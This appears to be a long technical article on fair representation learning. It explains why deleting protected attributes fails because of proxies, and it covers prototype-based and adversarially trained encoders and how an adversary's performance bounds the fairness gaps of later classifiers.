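# Removing protected attributes from learned representations for fair classification

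## Why deleting the protected attribute from the inputs is not enough

Lenders, employers and hospitals increasingly base decisions on models fitted to past records, many of which reflect past discrimination. Deleting the column that holds a protected attribute, such as sex or race, before fitting a model often helps much less than one would expect, because the remaining columns together reveal the attribute. Fair representation learning methods instead convert a person's record into a list of numbers from which it is hard to guess the protected attribute but still possible to predict an outcome, such as income or disease.

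### The setting and the terms

Many researchers in the field test their methods on Adult, a set of records from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, count 48,842 people in it, with 14 attributes each. About a third are women, and 24 percent earn more than the threshold. X denotes the inputs (such as age, education and occupation), A the protected attribute (here sex), Y the recorded outcome (here high income), and Ŷ the model's prediction of Y. A lender faces the same kind of problem, but predicts loan default instead of income.

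In a neural network for this task, an encoder turns X into the representation Z, a list of numbers that is often shorter than the record. The rest of the network computes Ŷ from Z alone, usually by comparing a score between 0 and 1 with a cut-off. Ordinary training optimizes only predictive accuracy, so the encoder keeps whatever information in X helps predict Y, which may include a lot of information about A.

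The outcome rate of a group is the share of its members whose recorded outcome is positive. Suppose, in round numbers, that it is 30 percent for men and 10 percent for women. Demographic parity requires that both groups nevertheless receive positive predictions at the same rate:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1).$$

A model that marks 20 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women as high earners meets this condition, however many mistakes it makes. Equalized odds is a condition on the mistakes. It requires the same true positive rate in both groups (the share of actual high earners whom the model marks as such) and the same false positive rate (the share of everyone else whom it marks wrongly):

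$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=1)\quad\text{for } y=0,1.$$

Calibration by group applies to the score R before the cut-off. It requires that, within each group, a share p of the people with score p have the outcome, so $P(Y=1\mid R=p,A=a)=p$. A perfect predictor would satisfy equalized odds and calibration but violate demographic parity, because it would mark 30 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women. The criteria conflict more for realistic models.

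Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, point out that statistical criteria of this kind protect the average member of a group but guarantee nothing to any individual. Equalized odds and calibration also treat the recorded outcome as accurate. Data on reoffending show whom the police arrested, which differs from who committed a crime if the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others.

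One more quantity is useful, because it does not depend on any particular prediction. The mutual information between Z and A,

$$I(Z;A)=\sum_a\int p(z,a)\,\log_2\frac{p(z,a)}{p(z)\,p(a)}\,dz,$$

measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about A. It is zero only if the two are independent. In an evenly split population a person's sex amounts to one bit, so I(Z;A) runs from 0, where Z is no help in guessing, to 1, where Z settles the matter.

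### How proxies bring the attribute back

Deleting A achieves fairness through unawareness, which means that two people with the same X receive the same prediction, whatever their sex. But men and women do not, on average, have the same X. A proxy is an input feature, or a combination of features, from which one can guess the protected attribute. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel et al., 2024) gives the standard example, the correlation between ZIP code and ethnicity in the United States. Some banks relied on this correlation, intentionally or not, when they refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. Adult contains an obvious proxy for sex, a family relationship column whose possible entries include "husband" and "wife".

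A proxy that strong is easy to find, and one can delete it too. Weak proxies are more troublesome because they add up. Take two groups of equal size and a set of yes/no features, each of which matches a person's group 60 percent of the time, and suppose that within each group the features are independent of one another. A single feature is worth about 0.03 bits, next to nothing. Now guess whichever group most of the features point to. With 25 features, 15 point the right way on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.4, and the guess fails only when 12 or fewer do:

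$$P(\text{right})=\sum_{k=13}^{25}\binom{25}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{25-k}\approx 0.85.$$

With 101 features the average is about 61 and the standard deviation about 4.9, so a wrong majority is a two-sigma event and the guess is right about 98 percent of the time. Nobody who inspected the columns one by one would have called any of them a proxy for sex. (Real features overlap, so a hundred real columns are worth fewer than a hundred independent ones. Some of them are also much better than 60 percent.)

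A model does not have to guess A explicitly for this to matter. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, use a hypothetical loan model to show how regression moves the effect of a deleted attribute onto whatever correlates with it. Some loan clerks have set interest rates by the rule $y=\beta_0-x_1-a$, where $\beta_0$ is a base rate, $x_1$ is the applicant's relative salary and $a$ codes race, positive for White applicants and negative for others. The clerks ignore $x_2$, a coding of the ZIP code that is higher for wealthier neighbourhoods. To keep the algebra short, let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $a$ have mean zero and variance one, let salary be uncorrelated with the other two, and let $r>0$ be the correlation between ZIP code and race. Least squares on all three inputs recovers the clerks' rule and gives ZIP code no weight. Once $a$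 is gone, the best linear stand-in for it is $r x_2$, and the fitted model becomes

$$\hat y=\beta_0-x_1-r\,x_2.$$

ZIP code, which did not influence the clerks, now affects everyone's rate. A White applicant from a poor neighbourhood pays more than the clerks would have charged. The average gap between the groups has shrunk to a fraction $r^2$ of its former size but remains.

With many proxies, the surviving fraction is the share of the variance of $a$ explained by a regression on all the remaining features. For n features like those in the voting example, it is n/(n+24), so one table can show both calculations.

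| Number of features, each right 60% of the time | Majority guess of A is right | Share of the group gap that survives deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 4% |
| 25 | 85% | 51% |
| 101 | 98% | 81% |

Deletion works well when the remaining features are few and weakly related to A, and badly when the dataset is rich. Adult is not especially rich, with only 14 attributes, but deletion still fell well short there. When Feng and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to it, the average score for men was 2.39 times the average for women with sex among the inputs, and 1.95 times without it. Deletion therefore removed about a third of the excess over equal averages. Some of the remaining gap presumably reflects differences in hours or occupation, which readers may or may not consider unfair.

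### Race in medical images

Unlike tables, text and images have no column for the protected attribute that can be deleted. Cerrato and colleagues recount that Amazon's experimental hiring software reportedly marked down résumés containing terms such as "women's". The best-known demonstration comes from radiology.

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image-recognition networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, a task that radiologists had generally thought impossible. The nine datasets were three large collections of chest X-rays, with between 53,000 and 91,000 patients each, and smaller sets of chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen member of a group a higher score than a randomly chosen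 non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On chest X-rays from the same collection as the training data, the AUC was 0.94 to 0.99, and on the other two collections it was 0.91 to 0.98. On mammograms it was 0.81.

The team then looked for the proxy but did not find it. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, disease labels with at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build with about 0.65. When the team reduced the images to 160 by 160 pixels, the networks' AUC was still above 0.95, and at 4 by 4 pixels it was still better than chance. One ninth of an image usually worked almost as well as the whole image. The networks could even predict race from images filtered to leave only fine texture, which the team's radiologists could no longer recognize as X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that removing race from medical images might be impossible.

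Work since 2022 has narrowed down the cause. A good part of the signal seems to come from how hospitals take and process the images. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, summarize the main findings, including that one group could identify race from the grey-level histogram alone, which counts the pixels at each brightness and holds no information about the anatomy. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical settings such as the view position contribute heavily. *RadDiff* (2026) compared X-rays of White and Asian patients using a tool that describes differences between sets of images in words. It also attributes the networks' success largely to non-biological confounders.

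Gichoya and colleagues considered this explanation and discounted it. Their networks generalized from one hospital to another, and in two of the collections all patients had gone through the same imaging process, "presumably independently of race". That independence is an assumption. And if hospitals share a habit, such as imaging sicker patients in bed, a network that detects traces of it will also generalize between them.

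Studies of the heart point in a similar direction. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025), on MRI scans, located most of the signal outside the heart, in the fat under the skin and in image artefacts. Networks still predicted race accurately after the researchers had removed the heart from the images, and did worse on images cropped tightly around it. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that predictions of race from ultrasound videos were weaker, did not carry over well between institutions, and seemed to depend on known confounders. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can learn race or ethnicity even without images, from vital signs alone. The signal probably comes from a large number of traces, some of them bodily and many of them technical, which add up much as the yes/no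 features did.

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to find race, so their result does not show that a diagnostic model uses it. Sutariya and Petersen trained an encoder to diagnose disease, froze it, and trained a probe, a new classifier that predicts A from the encoder's representation. The probe reached an AUC of only 0.64. They also cite earlier work in which diagnostic models encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ordinary photographs, which suggests that learning to diagnose had added little. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, make the more general point that a representation containing only medically relevant features will still reveal group membership if the disease is more common in one group. A recoverable attribute is therefore a reason to check a model's errors in each group, but is not by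 itself evidence that the model's predictions are unfair.

### When deletion seems to suffice

Deleting the protected attribute sometimes seems to be enough. Feng and colleagues repeated their comparison on two datasets from PPDai, a Chinese lending platform, again with sex as the protected attribute. One dataset is used to predict whether each of 205,835 users will default on a loan for more than 90 days, and the other is used to predict whether each of 9,827 investors invests more than 73,000 dollars. Simple models did well on demographic parity on both datasets, and on the loan data none of the special methods produced fairer predictions than deletion alone.

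Feng and colleagues' explanation is that sex hardly matters for these outcomes. That seems right, since compressed records that still included sex also did well, so deleting it can't have made much difference. They add that even in the loan data, the remaining features of men and women followed different distributions. This did no harm when predicting default, but it might if the same records were used to predict something else.

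### A representation that others can use

Fair representations are meant for cases where one party holds the data and another trains the classifier. The data owner holds X and A, trains an encoder, and releases only the representation Z. The data user then trains any classifier they like on Z, for a purpose the owner may not know, and the result should still be fair. Cerrato and colleagues call the two parties a trusted regulator and a data user, and regard this division of labour as the only advantage unique to fair representations. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, consider third parties with unknown objectives. Chouldechova and Roth describe the product as data that others may in principle use "without any risk of disparate outcomes".

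If Z has the same distribution in every group (marginal invariance, equivalent to I(Z;A) = 0), then so does any prediction computed from Z, and any classifier the user applies to Z satisfies demographic parity. If Z has the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome Y (class-conditional invariance), the same reasoning gives equalized odds, as Parikh and colleagues set out, but only for the particular Y that the owner had in mind. Both arguments assume that the user adds nothing to Z. If the user joins Z to another file on the same people, such as one containing ZIP codes, a classifier can again use proxies for the protected attribute.

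No real encoder removes A completely, but the harm the remainder can do is limited by how well A can be guessed from Z. Any yes/no rule based on Z is also a guess of A, if "yes" is read as "man" and "no" as "woman". If the rule gives a yes to a share $p_1$ of men and $p_0$ of women, the guess is right for $p_1$ of the men and $1-p_0$ of the women, and the average of the two is $(1+p_1-p_0)/2$. If b is the best average that any guess from Z can reach, no rule based on Z can have a demographic parity gap larger than 2b − 1. In the example with 25 features, b is about 0.85, so a careless or malicious user could produce a gap of roughly 70 percentage points. With b = 0.55, the gap could be at most 10 points.

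It is hard to show that no model can recover the protected attribute, because the data owner can test only particular models. Chouldechova and Roth warn that a user with a more powerful model may recover the attribute even if the owner's model could not. Cerrato and colleagues have since given reasons to take this warning seriously.

### The first method: prototypes

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, were the first to learn a representation of this kind from data. They built on a framework by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues that also mapped people to an intermediate representation. That framework required a predefined measure of how similar any two people are, and it had no procedure for people outside the original dataset. Zemel and colleagues wanted an "impartial party" to build the mapping once, after which vendors could build classifiers on it.

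Their encoder describes each person by their resemblance to K prototypes. A prototype $v_k$ is a point in the same space as the records, an imaginary person with an age, an education and so on. The nearer a record x lies to a prototype, the higher the probability that links the two:

$$M_k(x)=\frac{\exp(-d(x,v_k))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(-d(x,v_j))},$$

where d is a squared distance with a learned weight for each feature. The K probabilities are the representation. Training shifts the prototypes and adjusts the weights so as to minimise a loss with three parts,

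$$L=\lambda_z L_z+\lambda_x L_x+\lambda_y L_y .$$

The fairness term $L_z$ compares women's and men's average probabilities of being assigned to each prototype and adds up the absolute differences. The reconstruction term $L_x$ rebuilds every record as a mixture of the prototypes in the proportions $M_k(x)$ and adds up the squared errors, which discourages the encoder from discarding information that a later user might want. The prediction term $L_y$ gives each prototype a number $w_k$ between 0 and 1, predicts $\hat y=\sum_k M_k(x)\,w_k$, and penalises predictions far from the recorded outcome. The three λ's set the relative weights of these terms, and Zemel and colleagues chose them by a search on validation data.

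If $L_z$ is zero, both groups have the same average $M_k$ for every prototype. A group's average prediction is the sum of these averages times $w_k$, so it is also the same for both groups. But equal averages are weaker than equal distributions. Suppose there are two prototypes, and every woman has probabilities of one half and one half, while half of the men have (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1). The averages agree and $L_z$ is zero, yet the probabilities show who is a man and who is a woman. A weighted sum of the probabilities cannot use this to give the groups different average predictions, and Zemel and colleagues say that their result depends on the classifier being linear. A nonlinear classifier can use it, and so, in less extreme cases, can a simple cut-off. The owner could make the distributions equal by releasing a single prototype per person, drawn at random with probabilities $M_k(x)$,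 but the record would be much coarser.

Zemel and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. The protected attribute was sex in Adult, age in a dataset of 1,000 German bank customers, and being over 65 in a dataset of 147,473 patients, where the task was to predict whether a person would spend any days in hospital. They compared the method with ordinary logistic regression, logistic regression with a fairness penalty, and a method that relabels the training data. On all three datasets, the prototypes reduced the gap in average predictions between groups to very low values while accuracy stayed fairly high. On Adult, the average probability of each prototype differed by at most 0.0027 between men and women. A linear probe was much worse at predicting the protected attribute from the representation than from the original inputs.

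They also tested whether a data user could reuse the representation for a new task. They removed age from the Adult inputs, trained the encoder with income as the target, and then fitted a new linear model to predict age from the prototype probabilities. Compared with a model fitted directly to the inputs, accuracy fell by less than 7 percent and the gap between the sexes shrank by more than 97 percent. This is encouraging, but both the probe and the new task used linear models, for which the matched averages are enough.

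Unlike unawareness, the method of Zemel and colleagues gives the encoder A for every person it processes, though the data user never sees A. The encoder needs A because the feature weights in the distance function can differ between groups. Good grades in economics, for example, might predict success at university in one community, while excellence in sports might predict it in another.

The main weakness of the prototype representation is that it discards too much information, because it summarizes tens of thousands of real people using a few dozen typical ones. When Feng and colleagues reconstructed the Adult records from it, the mean squared error was 1.12, compared with 0.10 for their own fairness method and 0.02 for an autoencoder, a network trained only to compress its inputs and restore them. Zemel and colleagues named richer, multi-dimensional representations as a next step, and within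 a few years researchers were using neural networks to learn them.

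## Training an encoder against a network that predicts the attribute

The prototype method equalizes the groups' averages, but a nonlinear classifier can still exploit other differences. One way to find those differences is to train a second network, the adversary, to predict A from Z while the encoder is still learning. Training adjusts the encoder's weights to make the adversary's predictions worse, so nobody has to specify in advance which statistics of the two groups should match. Edwards and Storkey (2015) brought this idea to fair classification in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work on representations whose components do not predict one another.

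### One training step

Edwards and Storkey's model has four networks. The encoder turns X into Z, and the other three take Z as input. The decoder rebuilds the record as $\hat x$, the predictor outputs a probability $\hat y$ that the outcome is positive, and the adversary outputs a probability $\hat a$ that A = 1 (on Adult, for example, that the person is a man).

A training step starts with a random batch of people whose sex and income the data owner knows. After running the networks on the batch, the owner computes three averages over it, marked here by a bar:

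$$C=\overline{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2},$$
$$E=-\,\overline{y\log\hat y+(1-y)\log(1-\hat y)},$$
$$D=\overline{a\log\hat a+(1-a)\log(1-\hat a)}.$$

C is the reconstruction error. E is the predictor's log-loss, which is small when the predictor assigns high probabilities to the actual outcomes. D is the adversary's log-loss with the sign reversed, so it is high when the adversary predicts well. A man with $\hat a=0.9$ contributes log 0.9, or −0.11, to D, and one with $\hat a=0.5$ contributes −0.69. In an evenly split population, D is therefore −0.69 for an adversary that outputs 0.5 for everyone, and 0 for one that is always certain and right.

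The overall loss is a weighted sum,

$$L=\lambda_x C+\lambda_y E+\lambda_a D.$$

On one batch, a small update to the adversary's weights raises L. D is the only part of L that depends on these weights, so the update makes the adversary better at predicting sex. On the next batch, the adversary stays fixed while a small update to the encoder, decoder and predictor lowers L. This update changes the encoder so that sex is harder to predict from Z, while income is easier to predict and the record is easier to rebuild. The two updates alternate until training ends.

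The other two terms keep the encoder from minimizing D by giving everyone the same Z. An owner who expects no further use of the representation can set $\lambda_x$ to zero, and one who has no particular outcome in mind can set $\lambda_y$ to zero. Edwards and Storkey do not prove that the alternation converges, but they note that it has often given good results in practice.

They compared the method with the prototypes on Adult and on about 100,000 hospital records of diabetes patients, where the task was to predict readmission and the protected attribute was whether the patient was White. They scored each method by its accuracy minus t times its demographic parity gap, varying t from 0 to 3 to represent different priorities. They tried 100 random settings of each method's weights and network sizes on each of five splits of the data. The adversarial method had the better average score at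 every t on both datasets, and the difference was statistically significant for most values of t. The prototype method also often got stuck during training. Shifting weight from prediction to the adversary reduced the parity gap on Adult roughly linearly up to a point, after which further weight made little difference.

The same approach works on images, whereas prototypes would have to build each picture out of a few templates. Edwards and Storkey added text to half of the photographs in a set of about 10,000 faces, and trained an autoencoder against an adversary that predicted whether a picture contained text. The autoencoder learned to fill in plausible faces under the text, although its training data never included the same photograph both with and without text.

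### Gradient reversal

Edwards and Storkey were inspired by a method for training a classifier on one kind of data and using it on another. For example, a developer may have film reviews labelled positive or negative, but want to classify book reviews that have no labels. Theoretical work by Shai Ben-David and colleagues suggests using a representation from which it is hard to tell films from books. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, trained such a representation against an adversary that predicts whether a review is of a film or a book. Fair representation learning replaces films and books with groups such as men and women. It has the advantage that the data owner usually knows the outcomes in both groups, whereas the developer has labels only for the films.

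Ganin and colleagues insert a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary instead of alternating between the networks. Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky had introduced this layer in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). When the network computes its predictions, the layer passes Z on unchanged. During backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects the loss, the layer multiplies the gradient by −λ. The layer has no trainable weights.

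Write $L_A=-D$ for the adversary's log-loss, θ for the encoder's weights, φ for the adversary's weights and η for the step size. Leaving out the decoder, one backward pass produces both updates:

$$\phi\leftarrow\phi-\eta\,\nabla_\phi L_A,$$
$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,(\nabla_\theta E-\lambda\,\nabla_\theta L_A).$$

Each update changes the adversary's weights to reduce its loss and the encoder's weights to increase that same loss. Here λ plays the role of $\lambda_a$ above. This version is easy to add to existing software and needs one pass instead of two. Its drawback is that the adversary takes only one step per encoder step, whereas alternating updates allow it to take more, such as ten.

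### Adversaries that are too strong or too weak

The two networks need to improve at a similar pace. Suppose the adversary computes a number s and turns it into a probability that the person is a man, $\hat a=1/(1+e^{-s})$. For a man, its log-loss is $-\log\hat a$, and the slope of this loss with respect to s is $-(1-\hat a)$. The gradient that the encoder receives from his example is multiplied by this slope. The slope's size falls from 0.4 at $\hat a=0.6$ to 0.01 at $\hat a=0.99$, so the encoder gets almost no signal just when Z reveals the most about him.

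This is likeliest early in training, when the groups still differ a lot. Ganin and colleagues point to a remedy that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues devised for image generators, which is to train the two networks on different losses. The encoder could, for instance, minimize $-\log(1-\hat a)$ for men, as if the correct answer were "woman". The slope of that loss is $\hat a$, so at 0.99 the signal is about a hundred times stronger. (Critics that estimate the Wasserstein distance, which come up under optimal transport, are another way round the problem.)

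A weak adversary produces a gradient that is large enough but points in the wrong direction. If the adversary has learned some accidental feature of the last few batches, the encoder removes that feature and keeps the real differences between the groups. Even a good adversary gives a misleading gradient if its weights stay fixed for too long. The encoder can then increase the adversary's loss most by swapping the groups' codes, so that men get the Z that women used to get. Z still reveals sex as clearly as before, and once the adversary reverses its predictions, the encoder can swap the codes again.

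Edwards and Storkey tried pausing the adversary's updates whenever its accuracy exceeded 90 percent, and the encoder's updates whenever the adversary's accuracy fell below 60 percent. They report that this sometimes helps. The thresholds presumably need adjusting to the data. In Adult, two thirds of the people are men, so an adversary that always predicts "man" exceeds 60 percent accuracy without learning anything.

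### How the best adversary limits the gap

Madras and colleagues asked what the adversary's performance implies about the classifiers that other people will later train on Z. Their method, LAFTR, uses the same four networks as Edwards and Storkey's but a different loss for the adversary. They imagine an owner who sells representations to indifferent buyers, who care only about accuracy, and hostile buyers, who want to discriminate. The adversary stands in for a hostile buyer. If even a hostile buyer can't produce a large gap between groups, an indifferent one won't produce one by accident.

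To make this precise, let h be a yes/no rule that guesses A from Z, and score it by

$$S(h)=P(h=1\mid A=1)+P(h=0\mid A=0)-1.$$

The first term is the share of men for whom the guess is right, and the second is the same share for women. A rule that gives everyone the same answer scores 0, and a perfect rule scores 1.

The reasoning behind the limit of 2b − 1 in the previous section applies here too. Any yes/no classifier g on Z is also a guess of sex, and its score as a guess is its own demographic parity gap. The best possible adversary, h*, scores at least as high as any other, and therefore

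$$\bigl|P(g=1\mid A=1)-P(g=1\mid A=0)\bigr|\le S(h^*).$$

Suppose the best adversary is right about 70 percent of the men and 65 percent of the women. Its score is 0.70 + 0.65 − 1 = 0.35, so no classifier on Z can have a gap of more than 35 percentage points. For example, suppose a classifier gave a yes to 50 percent of men and 10 percent of women. Treating each yes as a guess of "man" and each no as a guess of "woman" would be right about 50 percent of the men and 90 percent of the women. That would give a score of 0.40, which contradicts the assumption that 0.35 was the best possible. The limit can't be lower, because a hostile buyer could use h* as the classifier and get a gap of exactly 35 points.

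The proof requires h* to be the best possible rule. The network that the owner trained may not be, and then its score is only a lower bound on S(h*), which gives no protection. Suppose Z consists of two binary entries, which are equal for every man, (0,0) or (1,1) with equal frequency, and different for every woman, (0,1) or (1,0) with equal frequency. Each entry alone is independent of sex, so in an evenly split population, a logistic regression trained as the adversary predicts a probability of 0.5 for everyone and passes no gradient back to the encoder. The owner would conclude that Z is safe, but a data user whose model compares the two entries can identify everyone's sex and could produce a gap of 100 points.

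Edwards and Storkey prove a version of the limit that holds if the adversary is the best within some family of rules and the user's classifier belongs to the same family, which must also contain the reverse of each of its rules. For example, an owner whose adversary is the best possible linear rule has a guarantee against users of linear classifiers. These conditions may not hold in practice, because the owner does not control which classifiers users choose, and gradient descent does not necessarily find the best network even within the chosen family.

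The log-loss has the same weakness. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, prove that if the best adversary does no better than the overall shares of the groups allow, its input is independent of A. For any other adversary the inequality runs in the unhelpful direction:

$$I(Z;A)\ge H(A)+D,$$

where H(A) is the uncertainty about A before seeing Z, and both sides use the same units. Training an encoder against an adversary thus pushes down a lower bound on the mutual information, which can reach zero while the mutual information remains large. How often new probes beat the training adversary in practice is a question for a later section.

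### Giving the adversary the recorded outcome

Training against an adversary that receives only Z penalizes any link between Z and sex, including the link that runs through income. In the version of Adult used in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019), 31.0 percent of the men and 11.3 percent of the women earn more than the threshold. If Z contained only the true outcome, the adversary could therefore score about 0.20 by predicting that high earners are men. Training should remove this link if the goal is demographic parity, but equalized odds permits it.

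Madras and colleagues therefore give the adversary Y along with Z when the aim is equalized odds. Guessing that high earners are men then no longer shows that Z leaks information, because Y already identifies the high earners. The adversary has to distinguish men from women with the same outcome. Its score becomes the sum of the shares of correct guesses in four groups (men and women, each split into high and low earners), minus 2.

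The earlier proof applies to each outcome separately. If the best adversary correctly identifies 60 percent of the men and 55 percent of the women among low earners, no classifier using the representation can have false positive rates for men and women that differ by more than 0.15. If it correctly identifies 62 percent of the men and 58 percent of the women among high earners, the true positive rates can't differ by more than 0.20. LAFTR's total score is the sum of these two limits, 0.35, so the two gaps can't add up to more than that.

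Zhao and colleagues use two adversaries, one trained only on high earners and the other only on low earners. With unlimited capacity, a single network that also receives Y would be equivalent, but a small network has to fit two different problems with one set of weights. On Adult, the version with two adversaries reduced the equalized odds gap more than LAFTR did. Zhao and colleagues credit both the second adversary and a different loss function, but because they changed both at once, the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

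Class-conditional invariance also limits the demographic parity gap. If both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), the groups' rates of positive predictions differ only because their outcome rates do:

$$\text{parity gap}=(\text{difference in outcome rates})\times\lvert TPR-FPR\rvert .$$

With a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.08, the parity gap on Adult would be 0.20 × 0.52, or about 10 points. Under equalized odds it can never exceed 20 points, the gap of a perfect predictor. An encoder that achieves equalized odds never makes the gap larger than it is in the recorded outcomes, but it usually leaves a substantial part of it.

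Zhao and colleagues also wanted predictions to be wrong equally often in both groups, which equalized odds does not guarantee. Suppose a model misses 45 percent of high earners and wrongly labels 5 percent of everyone else as high earners, with the same rates for men and women. The model is still wrong more often about men, because the share of high earners is 20 percentage points higher among them. The difference in error rates is 0.20 × (0.45 − 0.05), or 8 percentage points. To reduce it, their full method trains the predictor on the balanced error rate, which gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight. About a quarter of the people in Adult are high earners, so each high earner counts about three times as much as a low earner.

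On Adult, every other method in the comparison, including LAFTR, had error rates that differed by about 12 points between men and women. The full method brought the difference close to zero at its strongest setting, but total errors rose considerably. It did better on COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records used to predict reoffending. In COMPAS, 47 percent of the outcomes are positive, so the balanced error rate is close to the ordinary one, and the method lost less accuracy than its competitors.

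### The adversary's training data

The owner can also choose a fairness criterion by choosing which people the adversary trains on, without changing its inputs or loss. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* that these need not be the same people the rest of the network trains on. If the adversary trains only on high earners, the encoder removes only the differences between men and women among high earners, and the true positive rates become equal. If the adversary trains only on low earners, the false positive rates become equal. If it trains on both high and low earners, the aim is demographic parity.

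Experiments on the Adult dataset used gradient reversal and averaged ten runs for each setting. Data on high earners narrowed the gap in true positive rates the most, while data on low earners did the same for false positive rates. A mixture of the two improved all the measures.

A mixture leads to demographic parity only if it preserves each group's share of high earners. Suppose the owner collects 500 people from each of the four combinations of sex and income. Income is unrelated to sex in this sample, so an encoder could keep income fully intact while the adversary fails to predict sex. A classifier could then still give positive predictions to 31 percent of the men and 11 percent of the women in the population. An owner who wants parity should weight men and women equally but keep the mix of incomes within each group unchanged.

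Equal weight for the groups matters a good deal. Beutel and colleagues found that an adversary whose data contained as many women as men made the model much fairer than one whose data were 67 percent male, and that the results varied less from run to run. Accuracy also fell more. Madras and colleagues explain with a small example how an imbalance can disable an adversary that trains on ordinary log-loss. Z is a single bit, and only 5 percent of the people belong to group 1:

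| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 92% | 3% |
| Z = 1 | 3% | 2% |

The adversary minimizes log-loss by giving group 1 a probability of 3 percent when Z = 0 and 40 percent when Z = 1. Both are below one half, so its best guess is always group 0, and its score is 0. But the rule "group 1 whenever Z = 1" is right for 97 percent of group 0 and 40 percent of group 1, so it scores 0.37. A classifier on Z could therefore have a gap of 37 points even though the adversary's guesses score 0.

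Madras and colleagues average the adversary's errors within each group first, so that a small group counts as much as a large one, and replace the log-loss with the absolute error $|\hat a-a|$. Averaging within groups seems to matter more than changing the loss. The absolute error is closer to the quantity in the proof but, as they acknowledge, hard to optimize. The magnitude of its slope with respect to $s$ is $\hat a(1-\hat a)$, which vanishes whether the adversary is confidently right or confidently wrong, so an adversary with bad initial weights learns slowly. Zhao and colleagues returned to the log-loss but weighted it to correct for the imbalance, and got smaller equalized odds gaps than LAFTR on Adult.

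Only the adversary's data need to include the protected attribute, which many organizations do not collect. In most of the experiments by Beutel and colleagues, training the adversary on 500 people of known sex, or 1.5 percent of the training data, had a marked effect on fairness. This is encouraging for a company that can survey only a few hundred customers. A small sample can train an adversary well enough to improve the encoder, though it would hardly be enough to show that the adversary is close to the best possible.

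### An adversary that receives only the prediction

Zhang and colleagues attach the adversary to the end of the network. The adversary receives the model's output score before the cut-off is applied, along with the true label Y if the aim is equalized odds. Nothing constrains the internal representation, so the method produces a single fair classifier rather than a representation that others can use.

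They also change how the main network, which they call the predictor, combines the two gradients. Let W stand for its weights, P for the gradient of its prediction loss with respect to W, and Q for the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to W. With gradient reversal, W moves against P − λQ. Zhang and colleagues first remove from P the part that lies along Q:

$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\left(P-\operatorname{proj}_Q P-\lambda Q\right).$$

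For example, suppose a model has two weights, with P = (2, 1), Q = (1, 0) and λ = 0.25. Gradient reversal moves the weights in the direction (−1.75, −1). This improves the predictions but also makes them reveal more about sex. The adversary's loss falls because the first weight moves against Q. Removing the projection of P onto Q, which is (2, 0), from P changes the direction to (0.25, −1). A small step in this direction raises the adversary's loss and still lowers the prediction loss, although by less than before. Zhang and colleagues keep the λQ term because random variation between batches would otherwise help the adversary. The rule is somewhat wasteful, because it removes the part of P along Q even when that part would have hurt the adversary.

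An artificial example in the same paper shows what the trained model does with the protected attribute. A hidden quantity is on average one unit higher in group 1 than in group 0. The model receives the group r and a noisy measurement u of the hidden quantity, and predicts whether a second noisy measurement is positive. Ordinary logistic regression gives positive weight to both inputs, with a score of about 0.7u + 0.7r. Deleting r would not remove the group difference, because u is a proxy for it. When trained for demographic parity against an adversary, the score becomes about

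$$0.6u-0.6r+0.6.$$

The weight on r is now negative and cancels the average difference in u, since u − r has the same distribution in both groups. The model has to use the group as an input to be independent of it. Zemel and colleagues gave A to their encoder for a similar reason, and the encoder in LAFTR can also take A as an input.

The method also works when the protected attribute is continuous. Zhang and colleagues applied it to word analogies, using a measure of how male or female a word is as A. For "he is to she as doctor is to ...", the ordinary model ranked "nurse" first, followed by "nanny" and "fiancée". After adversarial training, "nurse" was still first, but "obstetrician" and "pediatrician" came next.

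In theory, an adversary on the prediction gives a narrower but more reliable guarantee than one on Z. A yes/no prediction allows only four rules for guessing sex (always man, always woman, man if yes, man if no), so we can find the best one by counting, which we can't do for a Z with 60 entries. But the guarantee covers only this one classifier. Madras and colleagues add that the best such adversary's score exactly equals the classifier's gap, so one could instead add the gap to the loss as a penalty, without a second network. In their transfer experiment, described in a later section, protecting only the prediction helped much less on new tasks than protecting Z.

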